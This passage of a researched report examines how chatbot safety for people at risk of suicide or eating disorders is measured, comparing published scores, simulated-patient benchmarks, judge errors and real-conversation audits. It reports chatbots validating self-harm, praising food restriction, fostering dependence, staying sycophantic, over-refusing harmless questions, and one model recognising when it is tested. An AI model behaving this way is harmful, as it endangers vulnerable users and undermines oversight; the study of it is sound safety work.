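Finally, the user may come to rely on the chatbot. Someone who gets sympathy at any hour has less reason to call a friend or book an appointment, and a model can encourage this by describing itself as a confidant who will always be there. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 made fewer such statements in conversations about disordered eating than the previous model. They noted that these statements rarely help anyone restrict food, but that a user who doesn't hear them may be more willing to look for other support.

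### Why a score for single replies misleads

Even without any of these processes, a low failure rate per reply can produce a high failure rate per conversation. If each reply fails with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 50 replies is

1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

A developer could truthfully report that 99% of replies were safe while two in five long conversations contained an unsafe one.

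Real failures are not independent, which can make the true figure lower or higher. They cluster because some users and topics are much harder for a model than others. If a model never fails in nine conversations out of ten but fails on 10% of its replies in the tenth, the average is still 1% per reply. Only about 10% of 50-reply conversations then contain a failure, but those contain five on average. Getting several bad answers is worse if the people who get them are also the people most at risk.

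A conversation is more likely to contain a failure if replies get worse as it goes on. A test of opening messages might correctly find a failure rate of 1% for first replies. If that rate then rose steadily to 5% by the fiftieth reply, about 78% of conversations would contain at least one failure. Testing more opening messages wouldn't reveal the increase.

All of these calculations count replies that fail by themselves. Thirty sympathetic replies about tiresome friends would add nothing to the count.

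### Anthropic's scores for messages and for conversations

Anthropic has published both kinds of score for suicide and self-harm, so readers can compare them for the same model. The table combines scores from Anthropic's December 2025 post and the system card for Fable 5.1.

| Published | Model | Single risky messages, no system prompt | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations on claude.ai |
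|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | Not reported |
| December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | Not reported |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | Not reported |
| September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% | 90% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% | 90% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% | 100% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% | 94% |

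Single-message scores all fall within about two percentage points of each other, while scores for conversations without a system prompt range from 56% to 86%. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 score almost the same on single messages but differ by eight points in conversations. Single-message scores would therefore be very little help to someone choosing between these models for a product that people in distress might use.

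For single messages, Anthropic writes clearly risky, harmless and ambiguous requests, and checks whether the model answers the risky ones safely. For conversations, its experts describe a user's personality, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user and responds to what the tested model writes. The conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. In the December tests, appropriate behavior included asking clarifying questions, offering resources without being overbearing, and not refusing or revealing too much, so a reply could fall short without being harmful.

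Compounding alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If each Fable 5.1 reply had an independent 0.7% chance of failing, a conversation would need about 73 replies for the chance of at least one failure to reach 40%. Unless the test conversations were that long, the rest of the gap must come from stricter grading, more difficult users, or replies that got worse as the conversation continued. The published scores don't separate these explanations.

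These scores also don't show that Claude got worse between December and September. Anthropic updates its tests, which changes the scores of older models. Fable 5, for example, scored 96% on claude.ai in the June system card and 100% in the September one. The samples are also small. Fable 5.1's score of 60% has a margin of error of 14 points, about what you would expect from 50 independent conversations. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but they scored 54% and 58%.

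The experts' notes on the conversations are more informative than the scores. The new model asked users directly about suicidal thoughts more often than its predecessor did, and it distinguished those thoughts from urges to self-harm without wanting to die. But in some replies that discouraged self-harm and directed the user to other people, it also agreed that self-harm brings relief, endorsed the user's fears about seeking help, or made an earlier bad experience with a crisis service sound slightly worse. These replies would all have passed a check for whether they discouraged self-harm, but they might have given a user who already distrusted helplines more reasons to avoid them.

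For disordered eating, Anthropic reports scores only for single messages, where Fable 5.1 was harmless 95.7% of the time without a system prompt and 99.4% on claude.ai. It leaves longer conversations to its reviewers. This gap is odd, because much of the concern about eating disorders involves advice and praise whose harm builds up over many messages.

Anthropic's system card for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, describes the model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another model, released on November 9, so the scores for Fable 5.1 no longer describe Anthropic's latest model.

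### Can a model change course?

In its December post, Anthropic also described a test of whether a model can recover once a conversation has gone wrong. The test used real conversations about mental health problems, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through the app's feedback button. Older Claude models had handled some of them badly. Anthropic gave each conversation to a newer model partway through, a technique called prefilling, and asked it to continue. The newer model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so changing direction is harder than answering well from the start.

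Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. Earlier replies evidently influence some models enough to make them respond inappropriately, but developers can reduce this influence.

The models did much worse on a similar test of sycophancy. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic hadn't selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. Even so, the company acknowledged considerable room for improvement. It attributed Haiku's better score to training that emphasized pushing back, which users can find excessive, and said it had reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5.

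The same models had done very well on another test, in which one Claude model acts out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges and a second grades the result. On that test, the three 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. But a model that seldom starts flattering a simulated user may still keep flattering a real one if the conversation is already sycophantic. That risk is more relevant to someone who has talked to a chatbot for months, particularly after an update puts a new model into an old conversation.

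### OpenAI's warning and the Raine lawsuit

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also said that its classifiers sometimes failed to block content because they rated it as less serious than it was.

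The post gave no figures, so it doesn't show how long a conversation must be before the safeguards fail, or how often they do. Two months later, OpenAI estimated that its updated model stayed more than 95% reliable in longer conversations, by the company's own standards. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for that test, which makes the result more impressive, but what it means for a user depends heavily on whether the rate is per reply or per conversation.

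OpenAI published its warning on the day Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in California over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide that April. He first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it over several months. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information that helped him end his life. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that the company never intervened.

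OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It argued that Adam had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that he had bypassed its safeguards and broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

These are claims by opposing parties, not a court's findings, but ChatGPT could have made more than 100 referrals and also given the answers the parents describe. A high number of referrals doesn't establish that the user was safe, because a few replies in which the safeguard failed may endanger a person in crisis. Repeated referrals could also lose their effect if the user learns to skip them and the conversation continues as before.

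### Simulated users whose illness progresses

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* uses simulated users to study how harm develops without exposing patients to it. It starts from 18 reported cases of serious harm, three each for anorexia, depression, suicide, psychosis, addiction and homicide. One of the depression cases matches Adam Raine's. The researchers used GPT-5 to turn the cases into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, genders and incomes, and to write each user's messages in advance. The messages follow clinical models of how an illness develops. For example, a simulated user with anorexia begins with unease about food and ends with chronic, severe illness. Conversations average 19 user messages.

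Four models answered them without a system prompt: GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 and Euryale, a version of Llama that enthusiasts adapted for role-play and companionship. GPT-5-mini then rated 37% of the replies as making further harm more likely, 53% as making it less likely and the rest as doing neither.

The models varied widely around that average. In the main group of anorexia scenarios, the share of replies that made things worse was 10% for GPT-5, 19% for Gemma, 27% for Llama and 55% for Euryale.

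The researchers sorted the harmful replies into 15 clusters by similarity, two of which concern eating disorders. The larger one contains the praise for control over food described earlier, and Euryale wrote 58% of its 4,583 replies. The other has 1,952 replies that present fasting or strictly managing food as positive. GPT-5, by far the safest model overall, wrote nearly a third of them.

The replies in both clusters come mainly from early in the illness. In the larger cluster, 68% are from the first two of four stages, and in the smaller one, 60% are from the first. When a simulated user described alarming physical symptoms late in one conversation, all four models identified the danger and recommended professional help. They did worse when the user sounded pleased about a small act of restraint, which is when encouragement might do the most to establish the illness.

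Across all six conditions, GPT-5's share of harmful replies fell from 21% in the first stage to 7% in the fourth, and Gemma's fell from 51% to 32%. Llama's also fell, while Euryale's rose slightly. These declines don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's warning that safeguards weaken over time, because the symptoms became more obvious as the conversations got longer, and obvious symptoms are easier to respond to. The safeguards could have weakened even as the replies improved. Testing this would require an experiment that kept the symptoms constant as the conversation got longer.

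The study also can't show directly how harm accumulates, because GPT-5-mini judged each reply without seeing the earlier ones. A judge that sees one reply at a time can flag praise for skipping a meal without detecting that the model has given the same praise six times. The researchers withheld the earlier replies so that the judgment of one reply wouldn't influence the next. They instead gave GPT-5-mini a description of the scenario, including the harmful outcome they expected, which may have made it more likely to find harm.

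Many of the examples still depended on context. Sorting household papers and setting up automatic payments is usually sensible, but one user who mentioned doing so was suicidal and putting their affairs in order. Gemma praised the user's sense of responsibility. In another cluster, 1,725 replies romanticized loss and the user's attachment to an AI. Gemma told one user who was grieving for a discontinued chatbot that Gemma would always be a steady presence, which invited the user to depend on it instead.

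Some of the harmful replies were refusals. Llama wrote 98% of the replies in one cluster of 810, and most of these repeated that it couldn't help. However, GPT-5-mini didn't rate such refusals consistently, and it rated the same refusal as neutral in at least one conversation about violence.

### An audit of 810 conversations

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), published in Nature Medicine in August, instead uses simulated users who react to the chatbot. The University of Oxford, University College London and the UK AI Security Institute led the work. Their method, SIM-VAIL, combines five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from the conversation. For instance, some users try to get the chatbot to agree with them, and others want it to play down their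 difficulties or approve of something risky.

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* tested nine chatbots with 30 kinds of user. Each kind of user had three conversations with each chatbot, making 810 conversations and 6,367 exchanges, according to the study's slides. A model judge scored every exchange on 13 kinds of clinical risk, such as encouraging dependence, and clinicians annotated conversations to validate the scores. Scoring each exchange separately let the researchers track risk throughout a conversation, not only at its end.

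The audit found risk across many kinds of user and many of the chatbots. According to its project page, *SIM-VAIL*, harm often emerges gradually, as the chatbot's replies reinforce the user's particular vulnerability and the user responds in kind. Warmth and validation are usually good qualities in a chatbot, and developers train for them. But validating a user with mania may mean encouraging a reckless plan, and validating one with obsessive-compulsive disorder may mean reassuring them yet again. As with diet advice, the same reply can help one user and harm another, but here the harm comes from the chatbot's manner, which a content policy would be unlikely to forbid.

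Half of the audit's conversations had eight exchanges or fewer and none had more than ten, as Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* also reports. If risk builds up over ten exchanges, it could keep rising over months or level off, and the audit can't show which. Three conversations are also too few to judge how one chatbot treats one kind of user. If a chatbot caused harm in 20% of such conversations, all three would be harmless about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

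None of the five vulnerabilities is an eating disorder. Some of the findings may still apply to eating disorders, because reassurance-seeking in obsessive-compulsive disorder resembles repeated questions about food, but nobody has tested that with this method.

### Do simulated users push conversations towards harm?

Critics can reasonably object that such studies find harm because the researchers built it in. SIM-VAIL's users keep seeking agreement or approval for something risky. In the study based on real cases, the users' messages were written beforehand, so the users get sicker even if the chatbot gives perfect advice in its second message. Real people sometimes take good advice, change the subject or stop chatting.

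OpenAI saw a rise in policy violations by GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations but did not see it in trials with real users, which gives the objection some support. A failure rate from simulated conversations is therefore not an estimate of how often ordinary users come to harm.

But the objection doesn't explain the differences between models. In the study based on real cases, all four models received the same messages about anorexia, so the users can't be responsible for Euryale's replies making things worse five times as often as GPT-5's. Using fixed messages makes the comparison fairer, though the conversations are less realistic. In SIM-VAIL and in Anthropic's tests, the simulated user adapts, so a model that gives a slightly worse first reply may face a more difficult user afterwards.

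Some real users also pressure the model. People with anorexia may want to keep their illness, and people who feel hopeless may argue against every reason for hope. Anthropic's prefilling test used conversations from real users, and Opus 4.1 failed to recover in nearly two-thirds of them. These users had pressed a feedback button, so they may not be typical, but no researcher had given them a goal.

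In other respects, simulated users may make chatbots look too safe. They don't grow attached to a chatbot, lie awake talking to it or stop seeing their friends, and their conversations end after ten or twenty messages. Simulations are best at showing which failures are possible and which models are more prone to them, but finding out how often people are harmed requires studying real users.

### Ten days with people who have eating disorders

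In *Private Yet Social* (2025), Ryuhaerang Choi and colleagues gave 26 people with eating disorders a chatbot called WellnessBot and observed their conversations with it over ten days. The chatbot used a large language model and was designed to support recovery.

Participants valued talking with the chatbot about their experiences, which made them feel more capable of recovering. The chatbot was private like a diary but responded like a friend. This is a considerable benefit for people who hide their illness out of shame, and a chatbot that refused to discuss eating disorders could not have provided it.

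The researchers also found replies that could harm someone with an eating disorder. Participants often didn't notice them, partly because they trusted the chatbot without question. The trust that lets someone talk openly about an eating disorder probably also makes them less likely to question the advice they get. A developer who asked these users whether the chatbot had helped would have received mostly positive answers.

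A ten-day study of 26 people is too short and too small to show whether the chatbot made anyone's illness better or worse. A longer study would need to measure symptoms as well as satisfaction, because people can enjoy conversations that gradually harm them.

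## Tests that can detect indirect harm

Developers and researchers have six main ways to find out whether a chatbot harms vulnerable people. They range from counting refusals, which is the simplest, to following real users and measuring whether they get better or worse, which is the most demanding. The table lists them roughly in order of how much they can reveal.

| Method | What the testers do | Harm it can detect | Harm it can miss |
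|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rates | Send forbidden requests and count refusals | Compliance with openly harmful requests | Anything in the answer to a permitted request |
| Scores for single answers | Grade each answer against a rubric | Bad advice, missed cues, partial refusals | Harm that depends on unstated facts or builds up over time |
| Matched profiles | Change only what the model knows about the asker | Unequal protection, failure to act on a disclosure | Harm to people who reveal nothing |
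| Simulated patients | Have a model or clinician play a patient for several turns | Failure to ask about risk, replies that get worse | Reactions of real patients, effects of months of use |
| Audits of real conversations | Search logs and have clinicians review some of them | Failures in ordinary use, unexpected wording | Cases the search overlooks, whatever users do afterwards |
| Outcome studies | Measure users' symptoms and behavior over time | Actual harm, including harm nobody foresaw | Rare events, effects that appear after the study ends |

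### What refusal rates leave out

Testers measure refusals by sending a model requests it should decline and counting how many it declines. In *TRUSTMH-BENCH*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) based such requests on 14 ethical principles for mental health care, disguised them in various ways, and used a classifier to decide whether each of 12 models had refused.

The benchmark scores crisis handling separately from refusals. In the crisis part, a model has to identify the kind of crisis, estimate how severe the suicide risk is, and write a reply, which a model judge grades from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). None of the 12 models did well on every part of the benchmark.

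Refusal tests also become uninformative once every model passes them. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used four published sets of questions to compare Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support, with six general-purpose models. Two of the sets contain openly harmful requests or attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and all seven models scored close to 100% on those. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, ran the study and employs four of the paper's six authors.

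The third set covers self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, and comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The table shows how often the models gave potentially harmful answers to the set's eating disorder prompts, first as written and then with an innocent reason added.

| Model | As written | With an innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 8% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 34% |
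| GPT-5.1 | 58% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 54% |
| Kimi K2 | 38% | 91% |

A developer who used only the refusal tests would have concluded that these models were almost perfectly safe. Some prompts in the third set ask for harmful content, so better refusal training might prevent some of the failures. The comparison also favors Ash, because the general models had no system prompt for mental health. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that well-configured products built on those models might do better.

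The fourth set has 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had ranked by risk, apparently the same ones that Cantor's team used to compare apps with developer access. Ash never directly answered the 11 highest-risk questions, but it also directly answered the lowest-risk ones only about 5% of the time, while all three GPT-5 models always did. A low rate of direct answers on this test can therefore reflect over-refusal as well as safety.

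### Grading single answers

Testers can use a rubric to find bad answers to permitted questions, which a count of refusals would miss. Wang and colleagues describe CounselBench, for which 100 mental health professionals rated answers to real patients' questions on six clinical criteria. The benchmark also includes prompts designed to provoke mistakes. The raters found, among other problems, that models gave unauthorized medical advice.

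Anthropic uses single messages to test how its models handle disordered eating. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports how often the model replied harmlessly to risky messages and how often it refused harmless questions about nutrition, fitness or health.

| Model | Harmless replies, no system prompt | Harmless replies, claude.ai | Refusals of harmless questions, no system prompt | Refusals of harmless questions, claude.ai |
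|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.10% | 99.55% | 0.09% | 0.31% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.88% | 99.67% | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.70% | 99.70% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.21% | 98.63% | 0.12% | 0.35% |

These models rarely failed on either risky or harmless messages. But Anthropic has to sort the messages into those two groups before the test begins. A request for healthy snacks from someone who hides an eating disorder looks harmless. Anthropic counts only refusals as failures on harmless messages, so giving this person ordinary diet advice would count as a success.

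Anthropic's reviewers noticed that in longer conversations about eating, Sonnet 5 was slightly more likely than Sonnet 4.6 to calculate figures about a user's body and diet unnecessarily. It also more often suggested things to do after a user had disclosed disordered eating. It was generally supportive when it did these things. Neither behavior is apparent from the table.

Wang and colleagues used matched profiles to compare protection for different users. Such profiles can show that a model ignores a disclosure or is less careful with some groups, but not how it treats users who disclose nothing.

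### Simulated patients

Someone who only hints at a problem may say more if the chatbot asks, so testers use simulated patients to check whether it asks.

Spring Health, a mental health company, developed VERA-MH, an open-source test of this kind for suicide risk. Clinicians wrote ten fictional users, whose risk ranges from none to immediate and who differ in how openly they talk about it. A model plays each user for up to 20 turns with the chatbot being tested. A judge then rates whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them directly, guided the user to human help, kept the conversation supportive, and respected the limits of what an AI should do. The worst fault in each area determines the rating for that area, even if the chatbot's other replies were good.

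In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) compared the automated ratings with clinicians' ratings. They generated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and three clinicians rated each one. The clinicians' agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was 0.77 out of 1. Agreement between the main judge, GPT-4o, and the clinicians' majority view was 0.81.

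The most common fault, which the judge found in half of the conversations, was that the chatbot hadn't properly checked whether the user was suicidal or in danger. A chatbot can make this mistake without saying anything a content policy forbids.

All three clinicians gave the same rating in about 75% of cases. The most common disagreement between two of them was "best practice" versus "high potential for harm". A test that relied on a single clinician could therefore have produced quite different results for the same chatbot.

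VERA-MH is weakest for people who say little. Bentley and colleagues instructed a model to play users with particular levels of openness, but the clinicians perceived the intended level only 36.5% of the time. The judge's ratings also matched the clinicians' more closely when users disclosed their thoughts openly. All ten authors and six raters worked for Spring Health, which has since revised the test. Outside clinicians still need to check the current version.

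*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested many more models. It ran 125 combinations of model, system prompt and reasoning setting through the same 200 cases, which involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or no risk. Each conversation lasted up to 20 turns. K-Bench separately scores clinical judgment, exploration of the risk, and broader skills such as supportive conversation.

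Clinical judgment scores averaged 99.8 out of 100, while scores for exploring the risk averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22 to 93. Weaker models could sound supportive without asking the questions needed to judge how much danger the person was in. Leading models did well at both, and the best scored above 95 on the two combined.

A system prompt with therapeutic instructions lowered the combined risk score in 37 of 61 comparisons and raised it in 24. The largest reductions were in weak models. A company therefore can't assume that a prompt that makes one model safer will also work for another. Asking models to reason for longer didn't help on average.

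To check that the simulated patients were realistic, Vowels and colleagues compared their language with 50 real conversations between people and a chatbot called Amanda, and found the two similar. But the original studies of Amanda had excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison doesn't show that simulated suicidal patients talk like real ones. K-Bench also leaves out eating disorders and tests models through developer access, not in finished products.

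For eating disorders, the main test of this kind is mpathic's mPACT-ED benchmark, in which clinicians label helpful and harmful behavior separately. According to mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026), every model tested did worse on eating disorders than on suicide, both overall and in avoiding harm.

GeekWire reports that the eating disorder scores clustered around a neutral baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best and had the lowest rate of harmful behavior. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled severe cases better than subtle ones. GPT-5.2 was strong on supportive behavior but also the most likely to give harmful or risky information. A single score combining the two could have made GPT-5.2 look average. Axios points out that AI labs pay mpathic to help improve their models, so it has a commercial relationship with some of the companies it grades. Mpathic discloses this and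 says it applies the same standards to everyone.

KORA Apps, a version of the KORA child safety benchmark, tests 11 products through the interface a child would use, with the default settings. A model plays a child aged 10 to 12 or 13 to 17, and a model judge scores each conversation 0, 1 or 2. Each app has four conversations on each of 26 risks, 104 in total. The testers also make 22 checks of the product itself, such as what happens when a minor signs up.

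apgard ai's *Introducing the apgard Benchmark for Youth Mental Wellbeing* describes an extension of KORA's tool with finer categories for self-harm and restrictive eating, including requests for help with hiding them. This should correct an imbalance that Common Sense Media noticed in 2025, when it found that chatbots had improved greatly on explicit suicide and self-harm content but were still unsafe for teenagers with other conditions.

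The next table shows which of these instruments score a model's ability to recognize risk.

| Instrument | What it scores | Separate score for recognizing risk? |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTMH-BENCH | Refusals, crisis handling and six other areas | Yes |
| CounselBench | Six clinical qualities of an answer | No |
| Anthropic's single-message tests | Harmless replies and over-refusal | No |
| VERA-MH | Five aspects of a conversation about suicide risk | Yes |
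| K-Bench | Clinical judgment, exploring risk and broader skills | Yes |
| mPACT-ED | Detection, interpretation and response | Yes |
| KORA Apps | Conduct of each conversation and design of the app | No |

Anthropic's single-message tests, like the OpenAI scores described earlier, mainly measure whether a reply contains something it shouldn't. Anthropic also used longer conversations about suicide to test whether Sonnet 5 would remember an earlier sign of distress when the user later asked a factual question. Sonnet 5 identified the danger about as often as Sonnet 4.6 did, but more often went on to give details that could help someone act on suicidal thoughts. A test therefore has to score how the model responds to a risk as well as whether it recognizes one.

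Models may also behave differently when they can tell that a patient is simulated. The same system card reports that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behavior so far. Another problem is that developers can train on published test conversations. K-Bench keeps its cases private for this reason, while VERA-MH publishes its code so that anyone can check it.

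### Judge errors and small samples

Most of these tests use a model to judge answers, because clinicians can't read every conversation. Even a fairly accurate model can badly misestimate how common harmful answers are.

Suppose, as an illustration, that 200 of 1,000 answers are harmful. A judge catches 60% of the harmful answers and correctly clears 98% of the safe ones. It flags 120 harmful answers and 16 safe ones, so the developer reports a rate of 13.6% when the true rate is 20%. If the developer knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the result:

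true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (share of harmful answers caught − false alarm rate)

= (0.136 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.20.

If only 1% of answers were harmful, the same judge would flag about 2.6%, and most of those flags would be false alarms. With these error rates, it overestimates harm when the true rate is below about 5% and underestimates it when the rate is higher.

Judge errors can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model also gives harmful answers 20% of the time, but they are subtler and the judge detects only 40% of them. The reported rate would be 9.6%, and the second model would seem safer than the first. This is a particular risk with indirect harm because a developer that trains away the obvious failures may be left with those its judge doesn't detect.

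In the VERA-MH study, four judges caught 77% to 85% of the ratings that clinicians considered potentially very harmful. K-Bench's judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while individual clinicians agreed with each other on 89.4%. The higher figure doesn't show that the judge is better than a clinician, because a consensus cancels out some individual mistakes. If three clinicians and a judge each answered yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy and made independent mistakes, two clinicians would agree 82% of the time, but the judge would match the clinicians' majority about 88% of the time.

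High agreement is also weak evidence that a judge is accurate when nearly every answer passes. The K-Bench judge's ratings matched the clinicians' on all 1,270 items about clinical judgment, where most models score almost perfectly. A judge that passed every answer would probably have done nearly as well. Agreement was 87% on exploring risk, where models varied more.

Sample size matters just as much. If testers find no harmful answer in 300 independent trials, they still can't rule out a true rate of about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, because a 1% rate would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). In general, when testers find no failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

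If the judge caught only 60% of harmful answers, finding none in 300 trials would still be consistent with a true rate of about 1.7%. The trials also have to be independent, and 300 conversations with the same ten fictional users are not. KORA Apps has only four conversations for each risk. An app that failed slightly more than half the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all four, so the results are better evidence about an app as a whole than about any one risk.

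### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

A company with a working chatbot can study real conversations instead of inventing users. Slingshot AI randomly sampled 10,000 conversations with its chatbot, Ash, from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. A model judge checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm and flagged 800 for follow-up.

Ash has a classifier that monitors what users write and can show them a banner with crisis resources. The classifier had flagged 456 of the 800 conversations. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80. In 77 of these, Ash had given the user crisis resources in its own replies. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

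Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38% (3 of 800 conversations), but clinicians found no sign of risk in 264 of the 800. The rate was 3.75% among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed, which is the better estimate of how often Ash's own replies fail when the classifier misses a risk.

The judge could also have missed some cases, so clinicians reviewed 600 random conversations without knowing how the judge had rated them. They found six with signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in each. By the rule above, failures probably affect no more than 0.5% of all conversations.

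However, only six of the 600 cases in the random sample are relevant to people at risk. All six were successes, but that is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. The larger audit suggests that the true rate is much lower, but the random sample can't establish this.

Real conversations contain language that test writers might not think of. One user referred to self-harm in a private code they had explained earlier. The classifier didn't flag the code, but Ash recognized it and gave the user crisis resources. A test of typical phrases wouldn't have revealed either result.

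The audit measured whether people at risk received crisis resources, not whether the rest of the conversation was good for them. A reply that agreed with a user's hopelessness and then gave a helpline number would have passed, while one of the three failures involved a user who later wrote that talking to Ash had made the urge to self-harm go away. Stamatis and colleagues warned in a January version of their study that looking only for crisis-hotline text can be misleading.

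In that version, they described the three failures more as edge cases than as true misses. The newer version counts all three as misses and adds the random sample, which makes it more convincing. But the audit didn't cover eating disorders, and its results don't apply to general-purpose chatbots because Ash has specialized training and safeguards.

Outside researchers can't repeat such an audit on the most popular products. KORA's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* says that only AI labs can see what children ask, when they show distress and how their reliance on AI changes, and it calls on the labs to share such data with researchers. Sharing it would reduce users' privacy, because people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. Removing names may not be enough to protect someone who has described their family, school and illness.

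### Measuring what happens to users

Every method so far relies on someone's judgment that an answer is likely to hurt a reader. Only a study that follows users can check whether answers actually hurt them. Researchers would measure users' symptoms, record how they use the chatbot, and measure their symptoms again weeks or months later.

Comparing people who use chatbots heavily with those who don't would be misleading, because people may turn to a chatbot when they are getting worse. Random assignment solves this problem. Since researchers can't ethically give patients harmful advice, they could compare two versions of a chatbot, both acceptable to clinicians, such as one with ordinary safeguards and one that also leaves numbers out of diet advice unless the user asks for them. Developers often release updates gradually, so they could give a new safeguard to a random half of users first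 and compare the two groups before releasing it to everyone.

Even then, a researcher who reads that a participant is planning suicide has to act, which changes the outcome the study is meant to measure. The study would be dangerous without monitoring, but monitoring makes participants safer than ordinary users, so the results may understate the harm. Many researchers seem not to have dealt with this problem. According to Inflection Weekly, a 2026 review by Sohn and colleagues found that 23 of 39 chatbot trials reported no systematic safety monitoring.

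Consent also affects who takes part. Someone who hides an eating disorder from their family may not want researchers to read their conversations, and someone who doesn't believe they are ill won't join a study for patients. Researchers could recruit from the general population and give everyone a questionnaire about behavior, but they would need a plan for participants whose answers suggest a serious illness.

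The most serious outcomes are also rare. Suppose 1% of users in a study would normally harm themselves seriously, and a chatbot raises this to 1.5%. Researchers would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need only about 390 per group to detect a change of 0.2 standard deviations in a symptom score, roughly the size of Tessa's effect on concerns about weight and shape. Symptom scores are more practical, but a small change in symptoms doesn't show how many people came to serious harm.

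An average effect can be positive even when some participants got worse. The trials in Sohn's review had a pooled effect of 0.31 standard deviations on depression, a modest benefit. That figure could mean that everyone improved a little, or that 90% of people improved by 0.4 and 10% deteriorated by 0.5. Researchers should report how many participants deteriorated and compare this number with the control group, since some people would have got worse anyway.

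### What a sufficient test would combine

Outcome studies take too long to run before every release, so developers also need a test that predicts harm reasonably well. None of the instruments described here meets all the requirements for such a test, though mPACT-ED comes closest for eating disorders.

The test should include conversations in which people never disclose their illness. Scoring recognition would be pointless in these conversations, because a model can't recognize what nobody has told it. Instead, clinicians could rate what each answer might do to someone with an eating disorder, and healthy readers could rate whether the same answer was useful. An answer that both groups rated well would be the careful answer described earlier. Other conversations should contain hints or an open disclosure, to show whether the model becomes more careful when it has reason to.

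Several clinicians should rate each conversation independently, without knowing which model wrote the replies. Only one specialist rated the answers in *Food Noise & False Safety*, and the VERA-MH study shows that experienced clinicians can disagree widely. Disagreements between raters are worth publishing, because an answer that one clinician in three considers dangerous may deserve attention even if the majority approves of it.

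Developers should report the share of conversations with at least one high-risk answer as a separate figure, and break it down by whether users disclose an illness, hint at one or say nothing about it.

Testers should test the product as people use it, with its system prompt, memory, age settings and crisis banners. They should also test the model through developer access, where it can behave very differently. They need to repeat the tests after each significant update and ask each question several times, because a model can give a safe answer once and a harmful one the next time.

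Finally, the test should count over-refusals of requests from both healthy users and people who are open about their illness. The count should include unhelpful replies as well as flat refusals. For example, someone in recovery might ask for meal ideas and get only a suggestion to see a dietitian.

Such a test would be expensive but possible. With 300 conversations for each of the three levels of disclosure and three clinicians reading each conversation, there would be 2,700 readings, which would take 450 hours at ten minutes each. A developer could reduce this by having a model judge score every conversation while clinicians read a random sample, and then using the clinicians' ratings to correct the judge's figures. The sample would have to include conversations that the judge had passed, because otherwise the clinicians couldn't find harm that it had missed.
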